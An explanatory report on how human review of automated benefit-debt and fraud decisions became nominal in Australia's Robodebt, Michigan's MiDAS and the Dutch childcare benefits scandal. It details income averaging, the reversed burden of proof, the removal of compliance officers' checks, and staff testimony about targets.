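# Nominal human review in Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

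## The three systems and what human review was supposed to do

During the 2010s, public agencies in Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands used software to find people suspected of being overpaid benefits or obtaining them by fraud. The Australian scheme became known as Robodebt, the Michigan system was called MiDAS, and the Dutch case is known as the childcare benefits scandal. Each agency pursued large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong, and writers on automated government often group the three as cases where human review existed in name only. Human review here means that an official examines a case the software has decided or has flagged as a possible overpayment or fraud, either before or after the decision takes effect.

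Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to November 2019. The department paid income support to people who were studying, looking for work or unable to work, and the amount depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints its outline of the steps. Software compared the pay that employers had reported to the Australian Taxation Office with the pay that the recipient had declared. Where the two differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain. If the recipient gave no acceptable explanation or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly across the fortnights of the period, a method called income averaging. It then treated the recipient as overpaid in any fortnight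 where the result exceeded the income limit. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it, counting only debts based on averaging. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes about 202,000 other members of the same class action whose debts the department had worked out from payslips, bank statements and other information they sent in.

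Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion after the 2008 recession, and the state's auditor found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency hired private contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which checked eligibility and looked for fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the software also issued fraud findings and penalties without any official examining the individual case. Michigan called this use of fully automated decisions auto-adjudication. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) counts roughly 50,000 fraud cases from those years, involving about 40,000 people. Carr says 40,000 people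 were wrongly accused, but that number is too high by the agency's own account, because it later confirmed some of the findings. The often-quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from a state review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority also administers childcare benefit, which covers part of what parents pay for childcare. In 2013 it introduced a risk classification model, a self-learning program that scored applications for the likelihood that they were incorrect or fraudulent. An official then had to examine by hand each case the model selected. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* says that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, most of them from low-income families, were falsely accused of fraud. It objects, among other things, to the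 model's use of nationality. Amnesty, a campaigning organisation arguing a case, also blames harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and a ruthless recovery policy, all of which came into play after the model had made its selection. The affair brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, so anyone who knew the rule and had the wage figures could have redone the calculation on paper. The Dutch model learned from past cases, so the weight it gave to a characteristic could change over time, and it produced a score rather than a sum of money. An official checking a rule-based debt can ask whether the rule suits the person's circumstances, but a high score without reasons gives the official nothing specific to verify. The Australian rule was simple, but that was little help to the people who received the debts. The Commission found that no one could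 understand how the department had calculated them, because the notices gave no explanation.

### Where an official can act

An official can take part in such a process at four stages: choosing which cases to pursue, checking the evidence, making the decision, and reviewing the decision after a complaint.

Australian practice before Robodebt shows how the first three fit together. The department was already comparing its records with tax data, but a mismatch alone did not create a debt. According to the Commission's overview, as reprinted by barnoldlaw, the department selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer then went through each file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was an easy explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay information.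 The department could raise a debt only after that.

Review at each point catches a different kind of mistake. Careful selection stops the agency from sending letters in weak cases. A check of the evidence can show that two records that appear to conflict are both correct. At the decision, a reviewer can conclude that the evidence, even if it suggests a debt, does not legally establish one. Review after a complaint can correct any of these errors, but only for people who complain, and the agency may already have started to collect by then.

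The three systems gave different parts of this work to software. In the auto-adjudicated Michigan cases, the software selected the person, applied the rule and issued the finding, so officials had nothing to do until somebody objected. The online version of Robodebt worked much the same way when a recipient did not answer. The Dutch model only selected people, and an official then applied the rule and issued the finding.

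Human review at any of these points is nominal if the official lacks the time, information, authority or incentive to reach a different result. An officer with only a few minutes for each file could not follow up an odd wage record. An officer who saw only an annual total or a score would have no detailed records to compare with the person's own account. Even an officer with the whole file and enough time could not reach a different result if instructed to apply the average whenever payslips did not arrive. And if managers counted the debts officers raised but ignored the mistakes they caught, clearing someone would mean extra work for no credit.

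Any one of these defects can be enough to make human review nominal, so the share of flags that officials confirm is weak evidence by itself of whether review works. Officials might confirm nearly every flag because the flags are good, or because they have no way to disagree. The useful test is what would have happened to a wrongly flagged case.

### A worked example of income averaging

In this invented and simplified case, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$13,000 in all. The job ends, and for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year the student earns nothing and receives a benefit. The student reports all of this correctly. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150.

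The employer has told the tax office that it paid the student A$13,000 during the financial year. Averaging divides that sum by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight, including those in which the student had no job. That income is A$350 above the threshold, and half of A$350 is A$175.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
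| Benefit | None | Full rate |
| Overpayment inferred per fortnight | None | A$175 |
| Overpayment inferred in total | None | A$2,275 |

The student owes nothing but receives a bill for A$2,275. Robodebt also added a 10 per cent penalty to debts, officially called a "recovery fee", which would bring the total to A$2,502.50.

The tax record is accurate. The student did earn A$13,000, and the only error is in the timing. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, averaging would have put A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the others, and no debt would have appeared. But employers only had to state the financial year.

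If a second person earned a steady A$500 every fortnight of the year, drew benefit in the last 13 fortnights and declared no income, that person was overpaid by exactly A$2,275. The tax office has the same annual figure of A$13,000 for both people, so averaging gives the same answer for both. Checking the arithmetic cannot distinguish the two cases. Someone has to find out when the money was earned, which was the compliance officer's job under the older practice.

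The student's pattern is common among people on benefits. The Federal Court of Australia pointed out in 2021 that many recipients have casual, part-time or intermittent work that does not last the whole year, so an averaged figure is unlikely to match what they earned in a given fortnight. The Social Security Act based the benefit on actual fortnightly income, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor consistent with the Act.

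The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake over shorter periods. It averaged wages over a three-month quarter, which could place earnings in weeks when the claimant had not worked, and then treated the claimant's truthful report as a lie. When the agency later reviewed the cases that staff had worked on, this error was by far the most common reason for reversing a finding. The consequences for claimants were worse than in Australia because the calculation led to a finding of fraud as well as a debt.

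### Who has to prove the debt

A public body that claims money from someone ordinarily has to show that the person owes it. Under a reversed burden of proof, the person must disprove the debt or the fraud, and silence or missing papers count against them.

Suppose the letter about the A$13,000 is sent to the same student four years later. Robodebt went back as far as five years when it began. If the student has moved, the letter goes to an old address, no reply comes, and the department averages the income and raises the debt. If the student instead logs on, sees the employer's name and the correct annual total, and confirms them, the debt is still A$2,275, because the department treated agreement with the total as permission to average it. The Commission's overview, in extracts reprinted by barnoldlaw, says that people who confirmed their figures in this way received no warning of what would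 follow.

The student might instead object that the job lasted only half the year. Proving this requires payslips, which the student no longer has. At least when the scheme started, the department's website told people to keep payslips for only six months. The employer may have closed, or may not answer. The correct debt is zero, but the department will accept that only if the student can produce some other record it recognises, such as bank statements.

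In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of the people the department wrote to made contact. The designers therefore had reason to expect that most debts would be raised against people who had not replied.

The burden of proof affects what evidence a reviewing official has. An officer who opens the student's file after the deadline finds an annual wage figure, a declaration of no income, and no documents. If the officer is not allowed to drop the case for lack of documents, and does not ask the employer for them, the review will only repeat the first assessment. Under the older practice, the officer would have used the department's legal powers to get the pay records.

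Michigan's later re-examination shows how much this rule alone can change the outcome. The agency reversed fraud findings that had rested on averaged wages unless an employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and employers were often slow to cooperate. A missing breakdown therefore cleared the claimant, whereas the Australian student's inability to produce the same kind of document confirmed the debt.

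### How well the usual description fits

These scandals are usually described as cases that officials reviewed but in which they deferred to the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. The description is accurate only if an official looked at the individual case and had something to disagree with.

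By that standard it does not fit the early, online form of Robodebt, whose designers aimed to keep officers entirely out of most cases. Whether it fits the later forms depends on the version. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists four versions: a manual process, the Online Compliance Intervention, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. A footnote in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts reviews under the last three, and just under a fifth of them were under the Online Compliance Intervention. A "review" in that count is a case that the department opened, whether or not an official examined it.

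In Michigan, human involvement varied from case to case. MiDAS made more than 20,000 findings automatically, and Government Technology reported that the agency had acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the period when the system ran without human backup. No official deferred to the system in the automated cases, because none was involved. About 28,000 more findings had what the agency called "some level of staff involvement", which could mean anything from a single keystroke to a full investigation.

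The Dutch system comes closest to real human review, since an official examined each case the model selected. But according to Amnesty International, the official received no information about why the score was high. The official may have trusted the model too much, or may have had no way to tell a good selection from a bad one.

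## How Robodebt removed the compliance officer's check, 2015–2017

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer investigated when the income a person had declared did not match the tax office's records. By September 2016, the same mismatch could lead to a debt that no officer had looked at. To make this change, the department stopped asking employers for pay records in July 2015 and began replacing the officers with software a year later.

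### The check before 2015

The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits service Centrelink, had been comparing its records with employers' reports to the tax office since 2004. This produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments. Officers investigated only about 20,000 a year, or one in 15, because of the cost of checking the rest by hand.

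If an overpayment still seemed likely after a first look at the file and any contact with the recipient, the officer sent a legal notice requiring the recipient to produce payslips or other proof of income. Current recipients who ignored the notice could lose their benefits, and former recipients could face up to 12 months in prison. If the documents did not arrive or were inconclusive, the officer used similar powers to get payroll records from the employer, and could then try other third parties. No one knew whether there was a debt until the officer entered the pay for each fortnight into the department's debt calculator.

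Officers could also average a yearly income figure across the fortnights, but the department's guidelines allowed this only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted". According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officers seldom did this before Robodebt. When they did, the recipient had usually agreed to it, and other information suggested that the average was close to the truth.

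The law also left the 10 per cent penalty to the officer's judgement. The officer had to be satisfied that the person had refused or failed to provide information, or had knowingly or recklessly failed to declare income without a reasonable excuse. But Glenn notes that until shortly before his report, the department had automatically added the penalty to all debts except those of some pensioners, people with recorded vulnerabilities and people who gave personal reasons for misreporting. This part of the human check may therefore already have been weak before Robodebt began.

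### The plan for the other discrepancies

From 2010–11 the department could store the discrepancies it found, so the ones it never investigated piled up. By 2014 the staff of its Customer Compliance Branch were under growing pressure to do more reviews. In a June 2014 minute, they proposed using averaged tax data to decide what people had been entitled to. Department policy allowed averaging in too few circumstances for this to work, so they suggested promoting the change as a way to relieve third parties, such as employers, of a regulatory burden, even though employers' payroll records were the best evidence that an average was wrong.

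The staff believed that the law allowed the plan, and cited a section of the Social Security Act that permits averaging in specified circumstances. The Royal Commission said they had completely misunderstood the section. Later in 2014, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for social security policy, advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

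The Department of Human Services also compared averaging with the officers' manual method that year, before the scheme started. Just over 95 per cent of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department. That percentage includes differences of any size, in either direction, and Glenn found that averaging sometimes worked in the recipient's favour.

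A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which found two officials corrupt. The document before the ministers did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments.

### Officers who could no longer ask the employer

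The department tested the new approach in 2015 in two pilots, with staff still handling the cases in both. For the first, it picked 1,000 people with apparent debts from 2010–11 and divided the work between two sites. Staff at one site had an averaged debt ready before the recipient rang, while staff at the other averaged the income during the call. The second pilot covered 1,600 people over three financial years. Contact-centre staff calculated debts on the phone and passed cases that needed the full debt calculator to a processing team.

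Glenn reports that almost 70 per cent of the reviews ended in a debt, and that the average debt was A$2,546.21. Of the 40 per cent of recipients who made contact after the first letter, half agreed to go ahead on the tax office's figures. The other 60 per cent did not respond, which left one recipient in five whose case rested on anything other than the tax data.

The department counted 45 appeals, about 2 per cent, which was below its normal rate. By the time it wrote up the pilots, reviewing officers had finished eight of the appeals and changed the result in seven, mostly because of slight miscalculations. Eight cases are too few to give an error rate, but the low number of appeals was poor evidence that the debts were right, because many people had not answered the first letter.

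The Royal Commission found the pilot results alarming. In extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, it reasoned that if the full scheme had similar results, 60 per cent of reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they were based on averaging. This figure is rough because it may include people who did not respond but received no debt, and it leaves out people who made contact and accepted an annual total that the department then averaged.

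The department's final report on the pilots is dated 25 August 2015. By then Cabinet had approved the measure, and the department had been running an interim version since 1 July. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* calls this interim version the PAYG Manual Compliance Intervention program and identifies it as the start of Robodebt. PAYG (pay as you go) refers to the wage data that employers report to the tax office.

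The interim version covered 100,000 discrepancies. Officers stayed in the process, but they no longer sought pay records from employers or sent legal notices to recipients. Instead, the department sent an ordinary letter asking the recipient to ring the compliance team and warning that after 21 days it would decide using the tax data. If the recipient did not reply, or gave an incomplete answer, an officer calculated the debt by hand, using an average.

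Review was already nominal for people who did not ring. An official had the case and did the calculation, but had no evidence of when the person had earned the money, and the department had stopped its staff from asking the one party likely to know. People who did ring reached an officer who could listen to their explanation, tell them what to send and enter the details correctly. Glenn thought that when the project team moved the process online, it failed to see how much the interim version had depended on those conversations.

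### One case in the online system

The department released about 1,000 cases into the Online Compliance Intervention from July 2016 and began the full rollout that September. The table is based on Glenn's account of how the work changed.

| Task | Before Robodebt | Interim version, from July 2015 | Online system, from July 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | The riskiest 20,000 or so each year | 100,000 generally higher-risk cases | Software works through the stored discrepancies |
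| First contact | An officer, where necessary | Letter asking the recipient to ring an officer | Automatic letter sending the recipient to a website |
| Getting pay records | An officer, from the recipient and then the employer | The recipient | The recipient |
| Calculating the debt | An officer, from fortnightly pay | An officer | Software |
| If no records arrive | An officer may average after trying everything else | An officer averages | Software averages |

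Glenn describes a woman he calls Ms C, who in 2013 was studying, receiving benefits and working casually for several employers. Her pay varied between periods, and she maintained that she had reported her income as required. Under the old process, an officer would have looked at her discrepancy only if it ranked among the riskiest of the year, and would have read her file before deciding whether to pursue it.

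On 14 October 2016 she received a letter about the discrepancy. Such letters gave people 21 days to "confirm" their income online, and until January 2017 they contained no telephone number. Glenn criticised the omission as poor communication. The Royal Commission later found that staff, after taking advice on "behavioural insights", had deliberately left out the compliance number so that people would have to use the website. Managers also told compliance officers to direct recipients to the website, according to the Commission's overview as reprinted by barnoldlaw. The department was now trying to prevent the phone calls that had helped people in the interim version.

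Ms C logged in and found the system hard to navigate. She agreed with the yearly totals but did not know how to correct the fortnightly amounts. Under the old process, an officer would have asked her when she had worked, and could have written to her employers if she was unsure. The website let people enter their pay for each period, but many of those who complained to the Ombudsman had not realised that the software would average their income if they did not do so.

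The result was a debt of A$4,386.09. The software calculated debts and sent the notices without an officer. It also added the 10 per cent penalty if a person had not responded, or had said that no personal factors had affected their ability to declare income correctly. The letters did not make clear that a reasonable excuse could remove the penalty, so some people missed the chance to give one.

If Ms C had ignored the letter, the software would have sent her a reminder after 14 days. When the deadline in the reminder passed, the software would have averaged her pay over the period each employer had reported to the tax office and issued the debt.

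She asked for a reassessment on 2 November. The department wanted payslips, but one of her employers had closed and another had archived its records. On 9 December, eight weeks after the first letter and with her request still open, a debt collection agency demanded the full amount. She agreed to pay A$500 at once and then A$80 a week. Three days later a compliance officer mistakenly marked her case as completed, and she received a letter telling her she owed nothing. Staff at a Centrelink office told her the letter was wrong.

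In early January she wrote to the Minister for Social Services that she had lost her job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. After she sent in payslips and other evidence, the department finished a manual reassessment on 17 January and reduced the debt to A$507.55, less than an eighth of the original demand. A careful officer would probably have raised a small debt at the start. Her case comes from the Ombudsman's complaint files and may be worse than most.

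Officers still handled some cases in the online system. When the software could not accept what a person had entered, it generated an "error" for an officer to examine. The officer either fixed the entry and returned the case to the software or assessed the evidence by hand. Glenn was at first concerned that the threshold for sending a case to an officer was too high. A straightforward averaged debt was not sent to an officer because the software detected no error.

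Even when officers did see a case, they may not have been free to use what they knew. In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist about errors in the system. According to a summary of her account, officers "are not allowed to check the results" against evidence that the person or employer had already provided. This was one employee's account, and the department called her claims incorrect. But the Royal Commission took the department's need to introduce a manual check as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes an assessment that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

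### When the tax data became enough

The Royal Commission listed five differences between Robodebt and earlier practice, and ranked the change in how tax data was used as the most important. Officers had previously used the data to decide which files to open. Under Robodebt, the department treated it as the primary source of income information and could raise a debt even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed the figures.

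Once the department treated the data as enough to raise a debt, the recipient had to contradict it. The department's old notices had used its statutory power to demand information, and when nobody answered, the compliance officer contacted the employer. The Robodebt letters contained phrases such as "You need to tell us", but the department did not issue them under any of its powers to require information. It nevertheless raised debts against people for not answering.

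The other differences made it harder for recipients to correct errors. Averaging became automatic unless the department had received and accepted better information. The department moved the process online to reduce, and preferably eliminate, its staff's involvement. It also began reviewing several past years together instead of one year at a time, so recipients needed older records.

Of the items on the Commission's list, only the move online and the automatic use of averaging depended on software. The department could have had clerks apply the rest, and in the interim version it largely did.

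The software introduced errors of its own. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. It also mishandled particular allowances. An officer with the whole file might have quickly spotted a duplicated job, but recipients had to find such errors themselves, on screens that the department had not tested with users before the rollout. Compliance officers struggled with the system too.

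### A year's work every week

After September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files officers had previously investigated in a year. It told the Ombudsman that it expected to do about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken officers about 43 years to investigate at their previous rate.

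The department would have had to hire a great many people to keep the old check at this volume, and the budget depended on not hiring them. The government expected the whole package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt. The proposal that went to Cabinet estimated gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 a review, including those that would find no debt. The cost of any time an officer spent on a file would reduce those savings. The Commission found that keeping people away from staff was vital to the expected savings.

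The pilot results seemed to support the savings estimate. They raised debts in 69.6 per cent of reviews, with an average debt of A$2,546, or about A$1,770 per review. But many of these debts were calculated by income averaging, and nobody yet knew how much of the money people really owed. The full scheme would also cover lower-risk files. Officers had already investigated the highest-risk files from each year, and the Commission thought those had probably yielded most of the money there was to find. It concluded that the planners had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and that the savings would never have reached the advertised total.

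The department also underestimated how many people would need help. The letters gave no phone number for the compliance team, so people rang Centrelink's general lines, waited a long time and often reached staff who did not know how the online system worked. A risk plan from August 2015 had listed insufficient resources as a danger, but it did not include the extra demand if people could not use the website. Complaints to the Ombudsman about Centrelink rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. The department eventually had to bring in many short-term contract and labour-hire staff to deal with enquiries.

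The evidence on staffing describes a plan to do far more reviews with as little human involvement as possible, followed by hurried recruitment when the plan failed. It does not show that the department first cut its compliance workforce and then used software to fill the gap. The old process had never had enough officers to look at more than a fifteenth of the discrepancies.

Managers had little reason to slow down. The Commission found that the scheme's decision-makers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. In the extracts reprinted by Self Employed Australia, it describes intense pressure from senior management throughout 2016 and reports to the minister of unprecedented numbers of reviews. The briefings left out the concerns that staff had raised. A careful officer who found that a person owed nothing would have added one review to the count but reduced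 the savings.

### The human element and the department's defence

The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt's early automation had removed "the human element" and "was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). Ms C's case supports this, since the department corrected most of the error when somebody finally worked through her evidence by hand. Glenn found other complaints in which a more thorough intervention by an officer would have saved the person time and effort.

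The interim version complicates the finding. In that version, officers calculated the debts and averaged the income of people who did not reply, just as the software did later. The officers helped people who rang, but they could do little for everyone else while the department refused to contact employers. Replacing them with software allowed the mistake to be repeated hundreds of thousands of times, but a year earlier the department had already given up the means of catching it.

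The department and its ministers defended Robodebt by saying that little had changed. Two of the officials who developed the scheme told the Commission that averaging had "always been used" to calculate debts. This was partly true, because the old guidelines permitted it. Glenn was also satisfied that the data-matching was the same as before. He objected to press reports of a 20 per cent "error rate" because the figure was the share of cases in which the department contacted the person and then raised no debt, and the manual process had produced a similar share.

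He was right about what the number meant, but it does not show that the two processes were equally accurate. In the old process, an officer who heard nothing from the recipient looked for the pay records elsewhere. In the online system, if the recipient did not respond, the debt was calculated from averaged income. Errors in those debts would not appear in the figure, because it covered only people who had made contact.

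Officials also called averaging a "last resort", repeating the phrase with what the Commission called "metronomic regularity" when criticism grew in late 2016 and 2017. The old guidelines had made it a last resort by requiring officers to try every other means first, but under Robodebt the department used it after sending two letters. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

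The department's better argument was that people could correct their figures. This was true, and they could also ask for reassessment whenever they had new information. Glenn's investigation, which did not stop the scheme, found that the system would calculate a debt accurately if the person managed to collect the right records and enter them properly. He also accepted that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the department). The department could meet that standard without checking anything, because it had stopped collecting the information that would have shown a debt to be wrong.

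By the time he reported, the department had changed some of this. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems that emerged during the rollout.

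## What officers could do after they were put back into Robodebt, 2017–2019

In February 2017 the department restarted the online system under a new name, Employment Income Confirmation. A redesigned website, Check and Update Past Income, followed in October 2018. During these years the department hired more than a thousand extra staff and had officers ring people who had not replied to its letters. But it kept averaging the income of anyone without fortnightly records, so an officer who handled such a case calculated the debt the same way the software did.

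For a time the department had stopped raising debts automatically against people who did not reply. Tenille Collins, a director in the department, told the Royal Commission that she switched this off in December 2016, partly because of media pressure and partly because of her own misgivings. She said that the deputy secretary in charge, Malisa Golightly, screamed at her for about an hour. Golightly died in 2021, and The Mandarin's *Robodebt’s reckoning shows a system capable of countering itself* notes that the public will never hear her side. Collins believed that averaging for people who did not reply resumed "some months" after she switched it off.

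The fullest account of the officers' work after that comes from Glenn's successor as Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, who reported in April 2019. He relied heavily on the department's figures and written procedures. He was checking whether the department had carried out Glenn's recommendations, which did not include ending averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Manthorpe's report is therefore better evidence of what officers were supposed to do than of whether the debts were correct.

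### Calls to people who had not replied

Until early 2018, the department worked mainly on the cases of people who had contacted it. Many others had received a letter but had not answered it or had not finished the online process. Officers began phoning these people in February 2018, and from May the department worked through 8,000 of their cases a week.

The department hired 500 temporary staff for compliance work in September 2017 and another 1,000 in early 2018. People who rang the compliance line in the second half of 2018 waited about 50 seconds, much less than in the first months of the online system.

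Before raising a debt against someone who had not replied, the department now needed proof that the letter had arrived, such as a read receipt. An officer also had to make at least two genuine attempts to ring the person, using every number on file. If the person answered, the officer explained the process, encouraged them to take more time to find payslips or bank statements, and told them how to ask for a review. If nobody answered, the department could raise the debt from the tax data.

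Manthorpe describes a man he calls Mr B, who received his first letter by email in May 2017. The department got a read receipt and sent him two reminders, but Mr B did not recall the letter. In April 2018 a compliance officer rang him, suggested that he get his bank statements and offered him an extension. Mr B declined and accepted the tax office's figures. When the debt notice came in May, he disagreed with it, rang to complain and uploaded some of his bank statements the same day. The department then reassessed the debt and charged no penalty.

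Staff followed the procedures in this case, as Manthorpe says. The officer gave Mr B a fair chance to correct the figures. But after he declined, the department raised the debt even though the officer still did not know when he had earned the money. Before July 2015, an officer would have written to his employer. Manthorpe does not give the reassessed amount, so it is unclear how inaccurate the first one was.

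Mr B's choice was fair only if he understood how averaging could affect his debt. Until September 2018 the department warned people in its letters that it "may apply the employment dates and income from the ATO", the tax office, without explaining that it would average the income. By the time Manthorpe reported, the department had sent more than a million letters, and he was still not satisfied with the wording. The department did better on its new website, where it explained averaging and asked people without payslips or bank statements whether they were sure they wanted to go on.

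The department also tested a flyer with a worked example, which Manthorpe's office had suggested. In it, a woman called Susan earns A$3,300 over three fortnights. She owes A$1,015 if the department averages her pay and A$995 if she provides the real amounts. A reader could reasonably have concluded that finding old payslips would save about A$20. The department cut the debt of Ms C, the student in Glenn's report, by almost A$3,900 after it looked at her payslips.

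### What the officer could see and ask for

An officer with one of these cases had the employer's name, the employment dates and the total pay from the tax office, and whatever the person had declared at the time. If the person said they had left a job, the officer was also supposed to search the department's own records, because the person or the employer had sometimes already reported the departure.

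Any further evidence usually had to come from the person. The published guidance listed payslips, employer reports, separation certificates, payment summaries and bank statements as acceptable evidence. According to the guidance, banks could supply statements for up to seven years, but Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 financial year. By late 2018, some people could therefore no longer count on getting the oldest statements.

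The list did not include the person's own word. At a Royal Commission hearing, the department's former general counsel, Matthew Roser, said that an affidavit a Melbourne nurse had made for a court case gave credibility to her claim that she had declared her income properly. Commissioner Catherine Holmes doubted that this would have helped anyone else, and said that some people had had "an ice cube's chance in hell" of clearing their debts, as InQueensland's *Robodebt victims stood ‘ice cube’s chance in hell’, says commissioner* (2023) reported.

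Officers did have one strong power, which was to legally require an employer or a bank to provide records. Staff had used such powers routinely before July 2015. From May 2017, new guidelines told them to use the power for people who had genuinely tried and failed to get their records, who could not afford the bank's charges, or who could not reasonably be expected to get the records themselves. By December 2018, officers had used it about 570 times. The department raised more than 211,000 debts between May 2017 and August 2018 alone, so officers used the power fewer than three times for every thousand debts.

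Manthorpe counted this recommendation as met because the guidelines existed and staff were using them. But the guidelines were for people who asked for help. People who had moved house or were too ill to open a letter were the most likely to end up with an averaged debt, and they were unlikely to ring an officer and explain that their payslips were missing.

People who reached an officer could still have trouble. A man Manthorpe calls Mr A had a disability and had never worked. When a letter asked him to verify his income, his carer explained this to the department and added that a relative at the same address had a job. The compliance officer said Mr A should get documents from the relative's employer to show that the income was not his, and the reminder letters continued.

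Under the department's procedures, the officer should have referred the suspected anomaly for investigation, which would have stopped the letters. The department later gave feedback to the staff involved and changed its training. The mistake is still revealing because the officer first responded to a plausible explanation by asking for proof that the man, who had never worked, had not earned someone else's wages.

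The table sets out the officer's options under the procedures of 2018.

| Situation | What the officer could do | Basis for any debt |
|---|---|---|
| The person sends payslips or bank statements | Use the fortnightly amounts | Actual income |
| The person cannot get records | Search the department's files, or in some cases demand records from the employer or bank | Actual income if records arrive, otherwise an average |
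| The person accepts the tax figures | Explain the consequences and offer more time | An average |
| The person cannot be reached | Try to ring at least twice | An average |
| The income seems to belong to someone else | Refer the case for investigation | Depends on the investigation |

Under the procedures Manthorpe describes, an officer could delay a debt by giving the person more time or looking for records. If that failed, the way to finish the case was to average the person's income. None of the procedures let an officer close a case on the ground that a yearly total could not prove a fortnightly overpayment.

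### Who checked the result

After the department raised an averaged debt, it reviewed the evidence again only if the person objected, which they could do at any time. A compliance officer would then reassess the whole debt. If the person was still unhappy, an authorised review officer could carry out a formal internal review.

In response to Glenn's report, the department wrote to 114,653 people with debts from before 26 May 2017 to tell them they could ask for a review, which would also cover the 10 per cent penalty. Only 4,857 contacted the department, and 707 asked for a review. The department sent the letters by ordinary post or email without checking that they had arrived, and the letters did not explain why it had added the penalty. Some people no doubt accepted that they owed the money, but others may never have seen the letter.

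Luke Baker, who carried out formal reviews as an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017, told the Royal Commission that staff had received no training in how to review averaged debts. He said the debt team used to put an explanation on the file, but this was missing for Robodebt debts. Without an explanation, a reviewer has to start again or take the debt on trust. According to The QLDR's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, Baker found the way the debts arose "bizarre or magical". His evidence mostly concerns the earlier versions of Robodebt, and file notes may have improved after he left the role.

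The best evidence that the new arrangements worked is a fall in the share of debts that the department later reduced, including those it reduced to zero. Manthorpe reports that this share fell from about 16 per cent between July 2016 and April 2017 to about 8 per cent between May 2017 and August 2018, close to the figures for the department's other compliance programmes. Some of the fall was probably real, because people who reach an officer and send in their bank statements at the start are less likely to need a correction afterwards.

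The department reduced a debt only after the person had come forward with new information, so the 8 per cent figure does not measure how many debts were wrong. The figures also stop in August 2018. Officers had begun working at full speed through the cases of people who had not replied only that May, and many of those people could not yet have gathered any records. Manthorpe warned that the number of reduced debts was rising and might continue to rise. In November 2019 the head of the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare lobby group, said that by the government's own admission at least one debt in five had been reduced or waived.

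In July 2018 the department introduced one of the more useful changes for people who owed nothing, a software tool that estimated the outcome of a case before anyone wrote to the person. In a trial on 2,155 cases, the tool had correctly predicted 93 per cent of the discrepancies that turned out to involve no debt. By December the department had used its predictions to close about 67,000 cases without involving an officer or contacting the people concerned. Officers who doubted an average had no similar way to drop a case.

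### What staff said about targets and dissent

The procedures allowed officers to spend time on a case, but former staff say managers wanted speed. The strongest evidence is sworn testimony to the Royal Commission, much of which concerns the years before 2017.

A former compliance officer who testified as Craig Simpson said that his office ranked officers against each other on a spreadsheet of how many calls they had made and debts they had raised. "It was a total obsession with getting numbers," he said. Managers told officers whether they were meeting the performance measures, but not what the measures were. He and his colleagues noticed early on that some of the calculations rested on "invalid assumptions". When they raised this, managers replied that questioning policy was not their role, and in essence told them to shut up. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 41* (2023)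 lists his signed statement as an exhibit.

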